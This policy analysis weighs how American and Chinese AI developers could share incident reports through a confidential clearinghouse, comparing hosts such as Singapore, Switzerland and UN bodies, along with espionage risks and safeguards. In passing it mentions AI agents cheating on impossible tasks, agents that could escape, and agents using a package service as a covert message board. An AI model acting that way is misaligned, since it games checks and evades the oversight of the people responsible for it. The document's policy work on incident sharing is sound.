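An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a body through which companies in one industry, such as banking, warn each other about threats. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that this would be the first ISAC to cover a technology instead of an industry, and would probably also brief the government on what companies found.

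In February 2026 Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that officials were still reviewing a draft plan and had no timetable. As of early December the centre does not appear to have opened. The body announced in the EIN Presswire release *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) has the same name but comes from a private association. CISA may also have less influence than it did, because *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reports that public discussion of the task force has left the agency out.

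Gekker and colleagues argue for such a centre. They credit the Forum with some coordination but find gaps in who takes part, its depth on security and how it shares information during operations. They also note that a vulnerability may stop mattering within months as models change, so AI developers need to exchange warnings faster than most industries do. The experts they consulted ranked information sharing near the top for importance but only sixth for cost-effectiveness, which suggests that those experts expected it to be expensive or difficult.

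American companies can use several narrower channels. CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily telling the government and its partners about cybersecurity incidents involving AI. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse opened on 14 July 2026, as Gold reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), CISA recast it a month later as a service that sorts reports and removes duplicates before passing them to an existing disclosure platform.

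Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle as covering software vulnerabilities that AI has discovered. That would include the flaw in the package service that OpenAI's agents used, but not a finding that agents cheat on impossible tasks, because there is no software maker to send that finding to.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, has a scheme closer in design to a clearinghouse. Since October 2024, any organisation has been able to send MITRE a confidential report about an incident in an AI system the organisation operates. MITRE anonymises the reports and shares them with a group of contributors. Microsoft, Intel and JPMorgan Chase were among the companies involved at the launch, but no Chinese company was. Most of the group's members use or defend AI systems rather than train the most advanced ones. MITRE does not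 appear to have published how many reports it has received.

### Chinese bodies that could run a pool

China has potential partners for an exchange, but its developers appear to have no publicly known confidential scheme like the Forum's. Much of what foreigners know about Chinese work in this area comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that reports on it in English.

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance has the broadest reach among companies. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed its safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to test their models, protect data and be more open about risks, but did not agree to tell competitors about failures. The alliance could add a reporting agreement to these commitments. But a research institute under the industry ministry coordinates the alliance, so members would probably assume that the ministry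 could read their reports.

CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team, would be the easiest Chinese body to connect to a foreign one, because it already works with foreign teams. It would also worry American developers most, because the Ministry of State Security has access to CNCERT/CC's vulnerability database. Since it is a cybersecurity team, a report about an agent's training would reach people who mostly know about networks.

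The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in early 2025, brings together research institutes and universities and presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its researchers could judge a safety finding better than most officials. But it represents research organisations, and incident reports would have to come from companies.

### What governments have in place

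The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China, and found that 16 could identify and monitor risks by the end of August 2026. Only seven had stable arrangements for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and only six had stable incident reporting.

The assessment examined whether a country had an official reporting channel, whether the law required companies to use it and whether reporting covered near misses. The near-miss answer was based on legal texts, so a voluntary exchange like the Forum's would not count towards it. The reporting laws in California and China concentrate on serious events, so a country can have an official channel that receives no reports of the small failures engineers learn from.

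The official network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, started in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members have tested AI agents together and published shared views on automated testing. They could reproduce a reported flaw for a clearinghouse. But China is not a member, and the network was not set up to receive companies' confidential incident reports.

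| Body | What it collects | Who supplies it | Confidential? | Do Chinese developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, OECD monitor | Publicly known harms and hazards | Mostly journalists | No | They appear in the news, but need not cooperate |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities | Six American companies | Yes | No |
| MITRE's scheme | Incidents in AI systems that organisations operate | Any organisation | Yes, with names removed | None known |
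| Proposed American ISAC | AI security threats | Companies and government | Presumably | Not open yet |
| CNCERT/CC | Cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities | Companies and authorities in China | Not from the government | Yes |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Testing methods and results | Governments' own testers | Partly | No |

### Admitting Chinese developers to the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum intends to test sharing with advanced AI companies outside its membership, and it already has an information-sharing agreement, secure systems and lawyers with antitrust experience. If it let in Alibaba and DeepSeek, they would not have to negotiate these arrangements from scratch. The companies could start by sharing information about flaws in widely used software and leave capability warnings for later.

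But the American members also use the Forum against Chinese competitors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through it to detect distillation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, American authorities put the annual losses from such copying in the billions of dollars. If DeepSeek reported its failures to the Forum, it would be reporting them to companies that were looking for evidence against it. The Forum could move the distillation work elsewhere, but the same companies would still be doing that work while receiving DeepSeek's reports.

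American members might also respond by sharing less. If each of the six now contributes ten reports a year and would withhold half of them once Chinese companies could read them, the total would fall from 60 to 30. Three Chinese members would each have to send ten reports to restore it, and as newcomers they would have more to fear. Rules limiting how members use reports would provide little reassurance, because no member can inspect another's laboratory to check compliance.

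Congress may make it harder for Chinese developers to join the Forum. MeriTalk reports that the House bill excluding Chinese companies from a federal AI security programme also covers businesses with Chinese parent companies. That bill would not govern the Forum, but if a later law did and used the same definition, a Chinese developer could not avoid the exclusion by joining through a subsidiary in Singapore.

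### Linking an American and a Chinese pool

American and Chinese developers could instead each report to a pool in their own country, with a small relay between the two. The American pool might be the Forum, and the Chinese one a new service under the industry alliance. When the developer in Beijing found that its agents could escape, it would tell the Chinese pool in Chinese, under Chinese law. Staff there would remove identifying details from the report and send it to the relay, which would pass it to the American pool. Because the relay would never hold the original report, it could operate with a few staff and would have little worth stealing.

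WANO's regional centres work in a similar way. Most companies would find it easier to confide in people who know their language and legal system. The World Internet Conference also suggests specialist contact points in different countries, with agreed deadlines for responding.

However, the relay would always reveal the sender's country, so the sender would have little anonymity when only three Chinese developers could have had an incident. A flaw that any of the alliance's seventeen signatories might have found is much safer to report, since each would have only about a 6% chance of being the source. This is another reason to begin with ordinary software flaws.

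Splitting the reports between two pools also makes patterns harder to see. Suppose one flaw causes a puzzling incident in each country, and each pool forwards a fifth of the reports it receives. The chance that at least one report reaches the other pool is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. A single clearinghouse would have both reports from the start. For flaws that already have catalogue numbers, the two pools could find more of the matches by comparing their lists through private set intersection.

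A more basic difficulty is that each government could control what its own pool releases. If officials had to approve every report, the relay would work like the direct government channel that Karson and Koh propose, but more slowly, because reports would also pass through the two pools. The plan is worthwhile only if both governments approve certain kinds of report in advance and then let the pools share them without interference. Such an arrangement is easiest to imagine for flaws in shared software and very hard to imagine for a model's new hacking abilities.

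### Sharing only a form

Developers and governments could also keep their separate systems and agree to describe incidents the same way. The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the AI system involved and the harm it did, and countries can adapt it to their own laws. China does not belong to the OECD, but the World Internet Conference, whose contributors include several large Chinese technology companies, recommends drawing on the framework and adding ways to share near misses.

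A form for near misses would need extra questions, since there may be no harm to describe. It should ask what stopped the event, how close it came to doing damage and whether anyone had seen earlier signs. Answers to these questions would have made a report on OpenAI's May near miss useful to engineers.

Software security shows that rivals can share this kind of infrastructure. The American government funds MITRE to run the CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number. Huawei is one of the organisations that assign the numbers, which let engineers in both countries tell that they are discussing the same flaw. The arrangement has survived years of disputes over technology, though its government funding contract came within a day of expiring in April 2025.

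The main weakness of adopting only a common form is that it does not make anyone send a report. OpenAI could have filled out all 29 fields about the Medicare breach and still waited four weeks to email Australia. Categories can also go out of date. Gekker and colleagues warn against standardising AI terms too early, and a form written before 2026 might well have had no category for agents that use a package service as a message board.

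Even so, the form needs the fewest permissions, and American and Chinese developers could start using it now. They could each fill it out for incidents that are already public, beginning with the Hugging Face break-in, and compare the results. If their answers about the same incident differed, they could revise the questions before anyone had to trust a relay with confidential information.

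## Choosing a host: Singapore, Switzerland or an international organisation

Both a relay between an American and a Chinese pool and a single clearinghouse would need an office somewhere. In 2023, Guest and colleagues suggested Singapore and Switzerland for unofficial talks because each had fairly good relations with the United States and China. But a clearinghouse would keep companies' most embarrassing records for years, while a meeting lasts only a few days. Neither country appears to have offered to host a clearinghouse.

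### What a host has to provide

Both governments must accept the host, or at least let their companies deal with it. The host's law must protect the clearinghouse's staff and archives. The host must have, or be able to attract, engineers who can test a report. The office has to open within a reasonable time and pass on an urgent warning within hours. Its money should come from sources that neither side controls. The host must also be able to refuse if either government asks for a sender's name.

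Acceptance by both sides is a requirement, not just one of six scores. Suppose a committee scored each host from 0 to 5 on each criterion. A host that China rejected might score 0 for acceptance but 21 on the other five criteria, and so beat a host that scored 3 on all six, for a total of 18. Chinese developers would still not use the winning host. The clearinghouse can make up for some other weaknesses, for instance by hiring engineers from abroad.

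The host also has to admit both American and Chinese researchers. Xiao writes that they have fewer chances to meet, and that they need to be able to attend meetings without worrying that doing so will make future travel harder. She calls safe venues essential, including venues in third countries.

### What a headquarters agreement protects

A headquarters agreement is a contract between an international body and its host state, often with the force of a treaty. It normally makes the body's archives inviolable, so the host's police and courts may not search, seize or demand them. The host's officials may not enter the building without the director's consent, and nobody can sue staff over what they say or write in their work.

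Suppose a company sues a developer whose AI agent damaged its systems, and asks a court in the host state for the clearinghouse's file. The judge could order staff to hand it over unless an agreement with the host state gives the clearinghouse immunity. If the clearinghouse invokes that immunity, the judge has to refuse the request. The clearinghouse can normally waive its immunity, so its own rules should forbid it to disclose a sender's name that way without the sender's consent.

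The agreement binds only the host. An American court could still question an American employee who came home on leave, and Chinese officials could question a Chinese one. American investigators can also demand data that American cloud companies store abroad, so the clearinghouse would have to keep its records on its own machines.

A treaty body, which governments create by signing and ratifying an agreement, can get legal immunity more easily than a private foundation. But governments control it, and negotiations can drag on, as they have over the Pandemic Agreement. A private foundation is a sum of money that its founders commit to a fixed purpose under a board. Developers could set one up within months and run it themselves, but by default local courts could treat it like any other private organisation.

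The foundation is the safer choice under American law, because American developers could lose their antitrust protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act if they reported to a clearinghouse run by governments. Their lawyers might therefore object most to the body with the strongest immunity abroad. The best arrangement would be a foundation that companies control but that also has a headquarters agreement.

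### Singapore's record

Singapore has already brought American and Chinese AI specialists together. On 26 April 2025 it held an AI safety conference for more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments, according to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Euronews (2025) lists the United States and China among the 11 countries represented, and OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies. Participants produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of the safety research they thought most valuable. A second conference in May 2026 led to an updated list, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

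Agreeing on research topics is much easier than sharing failures because it doesn't require anyone to admit anything. Euronews names no Chinese developer among the attendees. The conference is therefore better evidence that Chinese experts will come to Singapore than that Chinese companies will send reports there.

Singapore's AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, could help with the testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently announced new activities in Singapore, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. That should bring more engineers to the city.

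Singapore's International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act lets the government protect a named body's archives and staff by issuing an order. The act was written mainly for bodies whose members are governments, so a foundation run by companies might need a special arrangement.

The closest precedent is a centre in Singapore that has shared information about piracy since 2006. Under the ReCAAP agreement, member governments report attacks on ships to the centre, which warns the others. China is a member, and the United States joined in 2014. In January 2026, President Trump ordered his government to leave ReCAAP and 65 other international bodies. Both countries were willing to join an exchange hosted in Singapore, but Singapore could not keep the United States in it, even though piracy is an uncontroversial subject.

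Singapore is not neutral in the legal sense. American warships use its naval base at Changi, and it signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. China, its largest trading partner, also has leverage over it. In 2016 customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan and kept them for two months.

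### The November chip rule

On 16 November 2026 the American Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that the chips may end up in China. It exempts shipments to companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States if certain reports are made. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November.

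A clearinghouse that wanted to reproduce agents' behaviour would need some of these chips. If the clearinghouse bought its own in Singapore, the US government could delay its laboratory by delaying the licence. It could instead rent computers from an American-owned data centre, but an American company would control the machines on which staff examined Chinese reports. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, the economist Ramkishen Rajan says two companies in the same building could face "quite different rules". The problem is smaller for ordinary software flaws, which staff can often check without these chips.

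Another part of the rule would apply to the clearinghouse in any host country. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Occasional tests for Chinese members would probably fall below that threshold, but staff should ask the department before offering them.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but can facilitate American checks on companies there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Checks on chip buyers are reasonable, but a Chinese developer would not want American inspectors to have access to its reports. The headquarters agreement should explicitly bar them from visiting the intermediary.

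Singapore has had less help from America in return. It is investigating Megaspeed, a local cloud company, over suspected false declarations about servers. The home affairs ministry says the American Justice Department and FBI did little to help despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

Washington might still accept Singapore as a host. The day after the announcement, Singapore's digital minister and the American official in charge of export controls met and praised their governments' record of cooperation. But the Commerce Department warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and further controls on chips. A government facing that threat would find it hard to refuse an American request for a file, whatever agreements it had signed.

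### Switzerland's neutrality

The European powers recognised Swiss neutrality in 1815. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state may not take part in other countries' wars or let the warring sides use its territory for military purposes. These duties apply to wars between states, so they don't cover how Switzerland should act in a dispute between the United States and China over AI.

Switzerland's experience of carrying messages is more relevant. When two countries break off relations, each can ask a third state to look after its citizens and interests in the other, and to pass on messages. Switzerland took on this role for the United States in Iran in 1980. In January 2020, hours after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the United States used the Swiss embassy in Tehran to urge Iran not to escalate.

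Swiss diplomats can evidently relay a message between enemies quickly. But when they relayed one to Iran, the Iranians knew who had sent it, and the diplomats did not have to judge whether a technical claim was true. Washington and Beijing also have embassies in each other's capitals, so neither now needs Switzerland to represent it to the other.

Both governments have been willing to meet in Switzerland, holding AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and trade talks there a year later. Brookings Institution China specialist Ryan Hass, in the institution's *From Geneva* (2026), calls the Biden administration's AI talks with China "shambolic" because the two sides were unprepared and had different ideas of the agenda. No host could have prevented those problems. Switzerland also plans to hold the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027, where it could propose a clearinghouse.

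### The dispute over sanctions on Russia

Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia days after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Critics argue that a country cannot punish one side in a war and still act as a neutral go-between. In August 2022 Russia refused on those grounds to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow.

The Swiss government says that the law of neutrality forbids military support but not economic sanctions, and that a neutral country need not be indifferent when one state invades another. It refused to let other countries pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine.

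The legal argument is sound, but the mandate still failed because a go-between needs both sides' consent. If China attacked Taiwan, Beijing would expect Switzerland to join European sanctions, as it did against Russia, and might withdraw its companies from a Swiss clearinghouse in advance. This risk is a weak reason to prefer Singapore, because Singapore also imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Switzerland did not adopt the European Union's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang.

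### What Swiss law and politics allow

Switzerland's Host State Act of 2007 lists the kinds of body that can receive immunity and lets the government grant it by agreement. Bodies founded by governments qualify most easily. The government may also accept other international bodies in particular cases, but ordinary non-governmental organisations do not qualify.

Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has a structure that would suit a clearinghouse well. It is a foundation under Swiss law with a headquarters agreement, and its board includes vaccine companies and charities as well as governments. But Swiss law reserves such agreements for bodies that work closely with states or international organisations and already have an international reputation. A new foundation backed by twelve companies would meet neither condition, so it would need support from Washington and Beijing or a partnership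 with an established organisation.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Zurich, and two Swiss universities released their own large language model in 2025, so the country has suitable engineers. But Switzerland was not a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, and the clearinghouse would probably have to build its testing team from scratch.

Washington can put pressure on Switzerland as well. In August 2025 it imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, then agreed in November to lower it to 15% as Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States. The chip rule leaves Switzerland off its list of five countries, but that could change. The same document formally cancels a rule of January 2025, never enforced, that would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. (Switzerland's reputation for discretion has also suffered from the affair of Crypto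 AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that American intelligence secretly co-owned.)

### A home in the United Nations

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A clearinghouse doesn't make rules or compel anyone, so this objection need not apply. But a UN host would have to persuade the Trump administration, which has declared the US exit from the WHO, that the clearinghouse would never start making rules.

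The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, gives some idea of what a UN body could do. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. The United States sent a White House science adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

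A panel of 40 experts presented its first report at the dialogue. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Its chairs left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The dialogue does not appear to have created any exchange of incident reports, and it has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

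In the consultations beforehand, governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If 193 governments controlled a clearinghouse's budget, most of them might prefer to spend it on helping their countries use AI rather than on passing warnings among a dozen companies.

David Edelman, who takes part in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, met people at a UN conference in Geneva who wanted a single place to deal with AI, "almost a clearing house". He thinks that is asking a lot, because international organisations may be even slower than governments. He also says that when UN officials call something intergovernmental, they generally mean that companies are not invited. A clearinghouse run that way would exclude the companies whose reports it needs.

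The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is more open because companies can join it, and both American and Chinese companies have. In July it launched a commission on AI whose members include heads of state and executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. At the ITU's summit that month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology began an initiative to pool resources for testing models.

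As a UN agency, the ITU also has strong legal protection. A 1947 convention makes such agencies' archives inviolable in every country that has joined it, including China, and the United States protects them under its own law. But the ITU's expertise is in telecommunications, and the new commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. The ITU would be more useful as a partner than as a host, because working closely with it could help a Swiss foundation qualify for immunity.

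### The OECD and the Shanghai organisation

The OECD's analysts know the subject from running its incident monitor. But China, as a non-member, has no vote on the organisation's budget or rules. Chinese developers would report to an organisation made up mostly of American allies, whose largest contributor is the United States.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization has the opposite problem, as none of the 29 countries that signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026 was Western. Its provisional headquarters is in Shanghai. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments. According to Xiao, some in Washington see it as China's answer to Pax Silica.

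American developers could hardly report their failures to an office in Shanghai. Even if Beijing granted the office full immunity, its staff would be subject to the secrecy and data laws that make Chinese companies nervous about reporting abroad. An office in California would be equally unacceptable to Chinese developers.

### Splitting the seat

The clearinghouse could put its legal seat and archives in Geneva and its test laboratory in Singapore. Singapore is in the same time zone as Beijing, and either office could take over if the other closed.

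Two offices working from nine to five would together cover only 15 hours a day in winter. The nine-hour gap would run from eight in the morning to five in the afternoon in California, when American developers would be most likely to report something. To close it, the clearinghouse would need a night shift or a third desk, perhaps in Canada.

The effect on secrecy depends on what each office holds. Suppose each host has an independent 5% chance of forcing its local office to open the archive at some point. If both offices hold complete copies, the chance that at least one copy is exposed is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. If staff encrypt the archive and split the key between the offices so that both pieces are needed to read it, both hosts would have to force disclosure, and the chance falls to 0.05², or 0.25%.

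Splitting the key also lets either host make the archive unreadable by withholding its piece. If the chance of that is also 5% for each host, the clearinghouse has almost a 10% chance of losing its records. With three hosts and a key that any two pieces can reconstruct, the chances of exposure and loss would each be about 0.7%. These figures assume that the hosts act independently, which they would not do if Washington threatened all three with tariffs in the same week.

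Splitting the seat between countries would also require two or three headquarters agreements, and reports would cross more borders. A small clearinghouse should probably start in one country and add a laboratory elsewhere once it has enough reports to test.

### The options compared

| Criterion | Singapore | Switzerland | ITU | OECD | Shanghai organisation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
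| Acceptance by both governments | Plausible | Plausible | Doubtful in Washington | China is outside | Very unlikely in Washington | Singapore or Switzerland |
| Immunity | By order, mainly for bodies of governments | Open to some foundations | Strong | Strong among its members | Depends on Beijing | ITU, then Switzerland |
| Technical skill | Has a safety institute | Universities and company offices | Mostly telecommunications | Incident data, little model testing | Unproven | Singapore |
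| Speed | Quick if run by companies | Quick if run by companies | Slow | Slow | Still being set up | A foundation in either country |
| Independence of funding | Members' fees | Members' fees | Mostly governments | Governments, led by the United States | Probably China | A foundation in either country |
| Exposure to pressure | High, over chips and trade | Moderate, over trade and sanctions | Both rivals are members | Mostly American | Chinese | Switzerland, narrowly |

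Switzerland is a slightly better legal seat, mainly because it has already given a headquarters agreement to a foundation with companies on its board. Singapore is the better site for the laboratory, as long as the Commerce Department licenses the chips. A public objection from Washington or Beijing to either country would outweigh these differences, and neither government appears to have said which host it would accept.

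## Espionage, capture and pressure from the host state

Wherever it was based, a clearinghouse would hold reports of weaknesses in the most advanced American and Chinese AI systems, along with the names of the companies that reported them. Today a spy would have to break into a dozen companies to collect all that. Suppose each company has a 10% chance of having its secrets stolen in a given year, and the clearinghouse has the same chance. Keeping a member's reports in both places would raise the chance of their theft to 19%, and a single break-in at the clearinghouse could expose all twelve members.

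A foreign government could get the reports by breaking in or by recruiting someone on the staff. It could also gain control through the clearinghouse's funding or appointments. The host state could put legal or economic pressure on the clearinghouse, or a foreign government could put such pressure on the host state.

### Breaking in from outside

In April 2018 four Russians with diplomatic passports parked a hired car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They had equipment in the boot to break into the organisation's wireless network and capture login details. The OPCW was investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, according to Radio Farda's *Russia's GRU Targeted Chemical-Weapons Watchdog, MH17 Probe, Dutch Officials Say*. Dutch military intelligence stopped the men before they got into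 the network and escorted them out of the country the same day.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* identifies the men as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The evidence includes their equipment, photographs from one man's camera, and a receipt for a taxi to the airport from a street behind a GRU barracks. They also had train tickets to Switzerland and had researched a Swiss laboratory that investigates chemical weapons. A clearinghouse with a separate test laboratory would therefore have to guard both buildings. Russia denied the accusation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). No court appears to have tried the men, but the Dutch published much more evidence than governments usually do.

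Intruders entered the servers of the Geneva-based International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on 9 November 2021 through a flaw that the ICRC had not repaired, and went unnoticed for about 70 days. According to ICRC (2022), they could reach the data of more than 515,000 people. The data were encrypted, but the intruders got access by posing as legitimate users (TechRadar, *Red Cross hit by cyberattack from ‘state-sponsored’ hackers*). They had written code to run only on the ICRC's servers, so the attack was clearly deliberate. CyberScoop reported that the ICRC had concluded that a state was responsible, but the outside specialists' technical summary did not name anyone.

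A hacker can also use a trusted organisation to reach its members. In November 2016 an analyst at the American defence company Lockheed Martin warned ICAO, the UN aviation agency, that intruders controlled two of its servers. WeLiveSecurity (2019) describes this as a watering hole attack, in which hackers plant malicious code on a website that their targets visit. In a report republished by Milénio Stadium, the Canadian broadcaster CBC said it had obtained internal documents suggesting that the hacker probably belonged to Emissary Panda, an espionage group with ties to the Chinese government.

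Nobody disputes that hackers broke into ICAO, but the extent of the damage is contested. South China Morning Post's *UN aviation agency ICAO was ‘hacked by Chinese group’* repeats a Canadian report that malware spread through the airline industry. ICAO called the reported risks to aviation "grossly inaccurate", according to Infosecurity Magazine. An AI clearinghouse would be a good base for the same kind of attack, because engineers at every member company would open its messages with little suspicion.

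### Recruiting someone on the staff

A government can recruit an employee to copy files instead of breaking in. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he looked up private details of accounts that criticised its rulers. The clearinghouse's intake staff could similarly expose anyone who reported anonymously.

Someone on the staff could also influence what the clearinghouse concludes. Singapore expelled Huang Jing, a professor of US-China relations, in August 2017. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Cancellation of Singapore Permanent Residence (SPR) Status* (2017) calls him "an agent of influence of a foreign country" who worked with its intelligence officers. It alleges that he gave supposedly privileged information to a senior colleague, who passed it to top officials, and says that the government declined to act on it.

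The ministry did not name the country or publish its evidence. The South China Morning Post reported that Huang, an American citizen, said he had done "everything required by Singapore law". The ministry then rejected his appeal, according to the newspaper's *Chinese-American academic loses appeal against Singapore expulsion*. The case therefore does not establish whether Huang did what the ministry alleged. It does show that a host could remove a foreign specialist without proving anything in court, unless a headquarters agreement gave the clearinghouse's staff more protection.

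### Control through money or appointments

Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of cipher machines, is the best-documented case of capture by purchase. American and West German intelligence services secretly bought the company in 1970, and the Germans withdrew at the end of 1993. Some of the machines it exported used encryption that its owners could break. More than 100 countries bought its machines, according to Swissinfo.

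These facts come from *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The committee interviewed 32 current and former officials, searched Swiss intelligence files and analysed a secret American history of the operation, which it judged authentic.

Swiss police had failed to establish the same facts a quarter of a century earlier. Iran had accused one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, of spying and imprisoned him for nine months. After the press took up his case, the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company in 1994. Only two could describe any tampering, and the rest knew just rumours. The search for the owners ended at a Liechtenstein foundation backed by German money.

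Most of the people the police questioned apparently didn't know who owned the company, so honest employees and a Swiss address are weak evidence of who controls an organisation. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that the Soviet Union and China had never bought the machines, because they suspected the company had ties to the West. Chinese developers would have good reason to be as wary of a clearinghouse in Geneva.

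Appointments can create suspicion even when nobody proves any wrongdoing. ICAO's secretary general after the 2016 break-in was Fang Liu, a former Chinese official. Security Affairs' *Only now we known that International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) was hacked* relays a claim by CBC's confidential sources that she rejected internal advice to investigate four computer staff, who had allegedly hidden their own mistakes. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese state-affiliated hackers infiltrate UN civil aviation body’s servers* goes further and describes ICAO under her leadership as having obstructed investigations. Neither account establishes that she acted for Beijing, and a director worried about her agency's reputation might have done the same. (As GISAID's dependence on its founder showed, control by one person can be a problem even without a government behind it.)

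### Pressure by the host state and on it

Swiss intelligence learned in autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG. It kept the secret and collected technical details of the company's weak machines so that it could break their encryption too. It later had the American services' consent for this. No Swiss defence minister heard about it until 2019.

GPDel found the arrangement lawful, and noted that Swiss law still lets the intelligence service use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign service to gather information about other countries. The Swiss government accepted that conclusion in *Fall Crypto AG* (Bundesrat, 2021). It blamed intelligence staff for keeping the operation from political control. It also said that foreign governments had hardly reacted, so Switzerland's credibility had not suffered.

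A clearinghouse with a headquarters agreement would have more legal protection than Crypto AG did. But ministers could sign such an agreement in good faith and never learn that their own intelligence service was breaking it.

A clearinghouse would also need the host state's intelligence service to protect it. The Dutch stopped the Russian team partly thanks to intelligence from a partner service. A host that can catch foreign spies is therefore likely to have foreign partners, and Switzerland's have included the Americans.

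Governments can also pressure an organisation's staff. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Netherlands, as the host state, could not prevent this because such sanctions work through banks and suppliers that want to keep doing business with Americans. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the president of the international police organisation Interpol, during a trip home from France. A Chinese court later imprisoned him for bribery, a charge his wife calls political. The United States could also threaten the host's economy, as its rule on chip exports to Singapore shows.

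### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to collect less. Developers need not include engineers' names, complete logs or training details on the reporting form. If an analyst has to see sensitive evidence, the developer can show it on its own machines, and the analyst can take away only a short note.

Staff should also delete senders' names early. Suppose members send ten reports a month and staff delete each name after 30 days. An intruder who stayed for 70 days, as one did at the ICRC, would find ten names on arrival and see about 23 more come in. If staff kept names for five years, the intruder would get more than 620. Early deletion therefore protects people who reported before the intrusion much better than those who report during it.

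Staff could leave follow-up questions in a numbered mailbox that only the sender can open. But after deletion, staff who no longer know who sent a report could also expose the sender by accident, for example by publishing a second notice that, combined with the first, fits only one company. GPDel criticised Swiss intelligence for creating the same risk by destroying files to protect its sources. The clearinghouse should check each new notice against everything it has already published.

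Balancing American and Chinese staff prevents either country from dominating the clearinghouse, but it may also give each government someone to recruit. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and American courts can order American employees to testify. People from other countries should therefore handle the senders' names, while American and Chinese specialists work on the de-identified reports. Keeping the group that handles names small also reduces the risk of a leak. If each employee has a 1% chance of working for a government, the chance of at least one informant is 18% among twenty people and 4% among four.

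Balancing the funding is harder. Suppose American members, Chinese members and members from other countries each provide a third of the budget as a group. With seven American and three Chinese members, each Chinese company would pay more than twice as much as each American one. Grants could make up the difference, provided the clearinghouse published who funded them and limited how much donors from any one country could give. A director from neither country who served a single fixed term would have less reason to please a government, since there would be no reappointment for it to block.

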